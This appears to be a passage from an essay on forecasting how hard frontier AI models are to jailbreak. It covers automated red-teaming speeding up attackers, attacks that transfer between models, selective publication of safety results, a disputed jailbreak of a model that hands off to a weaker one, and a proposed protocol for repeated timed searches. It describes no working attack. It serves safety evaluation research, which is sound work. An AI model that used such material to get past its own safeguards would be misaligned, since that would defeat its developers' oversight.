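If a developer makes a system ten times harder to break and new tools make attackers ten times faster, breaking it takes as long as before. AI is now speeding up the attackers. In the 2025 experiments by Nasr and colleagues, people still found attacks that automated search missed. By July 2026, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, OpenAI's GPT-Red had a higher success rate than human red-teamers, though mostly on prompt injections. Hours of expert time may soon be a poor measure of the effort needed to break a system, because an expert can leave a program like this running overnight.

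Attacks that succeed on one model can also save time on the next. *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15% to 50% of attacks in the 2025 agent contest carried over from one model to another. A team that tests several systems in a row is therefore better prepared for the last one, which makes that system look weaker.

The published results are also a selection. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute had until then shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies, and that the report contains only some of them. AISI warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast. Developers choose what to publish too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be nearly a fivefold drop in failures, but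 outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have published a smaller one. Among nine safety disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials.

Even deciding whether a jailbreak has happened can be difficult. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, someone claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed this. On sensitive topics, Fable 5 hands the conversation to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anyone forecasting the first jailbreak of Fable 5 would have to specify in advance whether a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 counts.

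### What a real forecast would need

The most useful addition would be to attack old systems again. If a system that took seven hours to break in 2025 takes a new team one hour in 2027, attackers have become about seven times faster, and researchers can correct the times for newer systems to account for that. The companies would have to preserve the old models and their filters, and the new team would have to be unaware of the earlier attacks. Researchers would also want a second measurement in which the team may use everything published since, because real attackers can.

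Each system needs several independent searches. Under the simple model used earlier, with the same chance of success in every minute, the precision improves quickly:

| Independent searches per system | The true ratio lies within a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39 |
| 5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 |

Ten searches of seven hours each take 70 hours of expert work, which a government institute or a large company could easily afford. Ten searches of 300 hours each would cost much more, so the strongest systems would probably get the least precise measurements. Teams should also report the searches they abandon. If a team gives up after 100 hours, statisticians can still use the fact that finding a jailbreak would have taken that team longer. Leaving the search out would make the system look easier to break than it is.

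The tests would have to cover the same domains and types of access every time, and testers would have to record attempts, computing, fees and closed accounts separately from hours. Researchers could then recalculate the cost as prices fall and AI takes over more of the work. Testers would also have to sort successful jailbreaks into categories fixed beforehand, so that they could use the Good-Turing estimate to see whether new mechanisms were becoming rarer.

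With six or eight rounds of such data, forecasters could fit a trend for each developer and domain and check it on rounds they hadn't used. Image researchers were able to fit scaling laws for robustness partly because their test stayed the same for years. A fixed set of jailbreak attacks would become outdated, but testers can keep the same rules for finding new ones.

Forecasters should make specific predictions before the next round of red teaming, such as a 70% chance that the median time across ten expert searches for a universal biological-misuse jailbreak on a named company's next flagship model will exceed 50 hours. One forecast proves little, but after a few dozen we could check whether the events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and whether the forecasts did better than assuming that the next system will take as long to break as the last.
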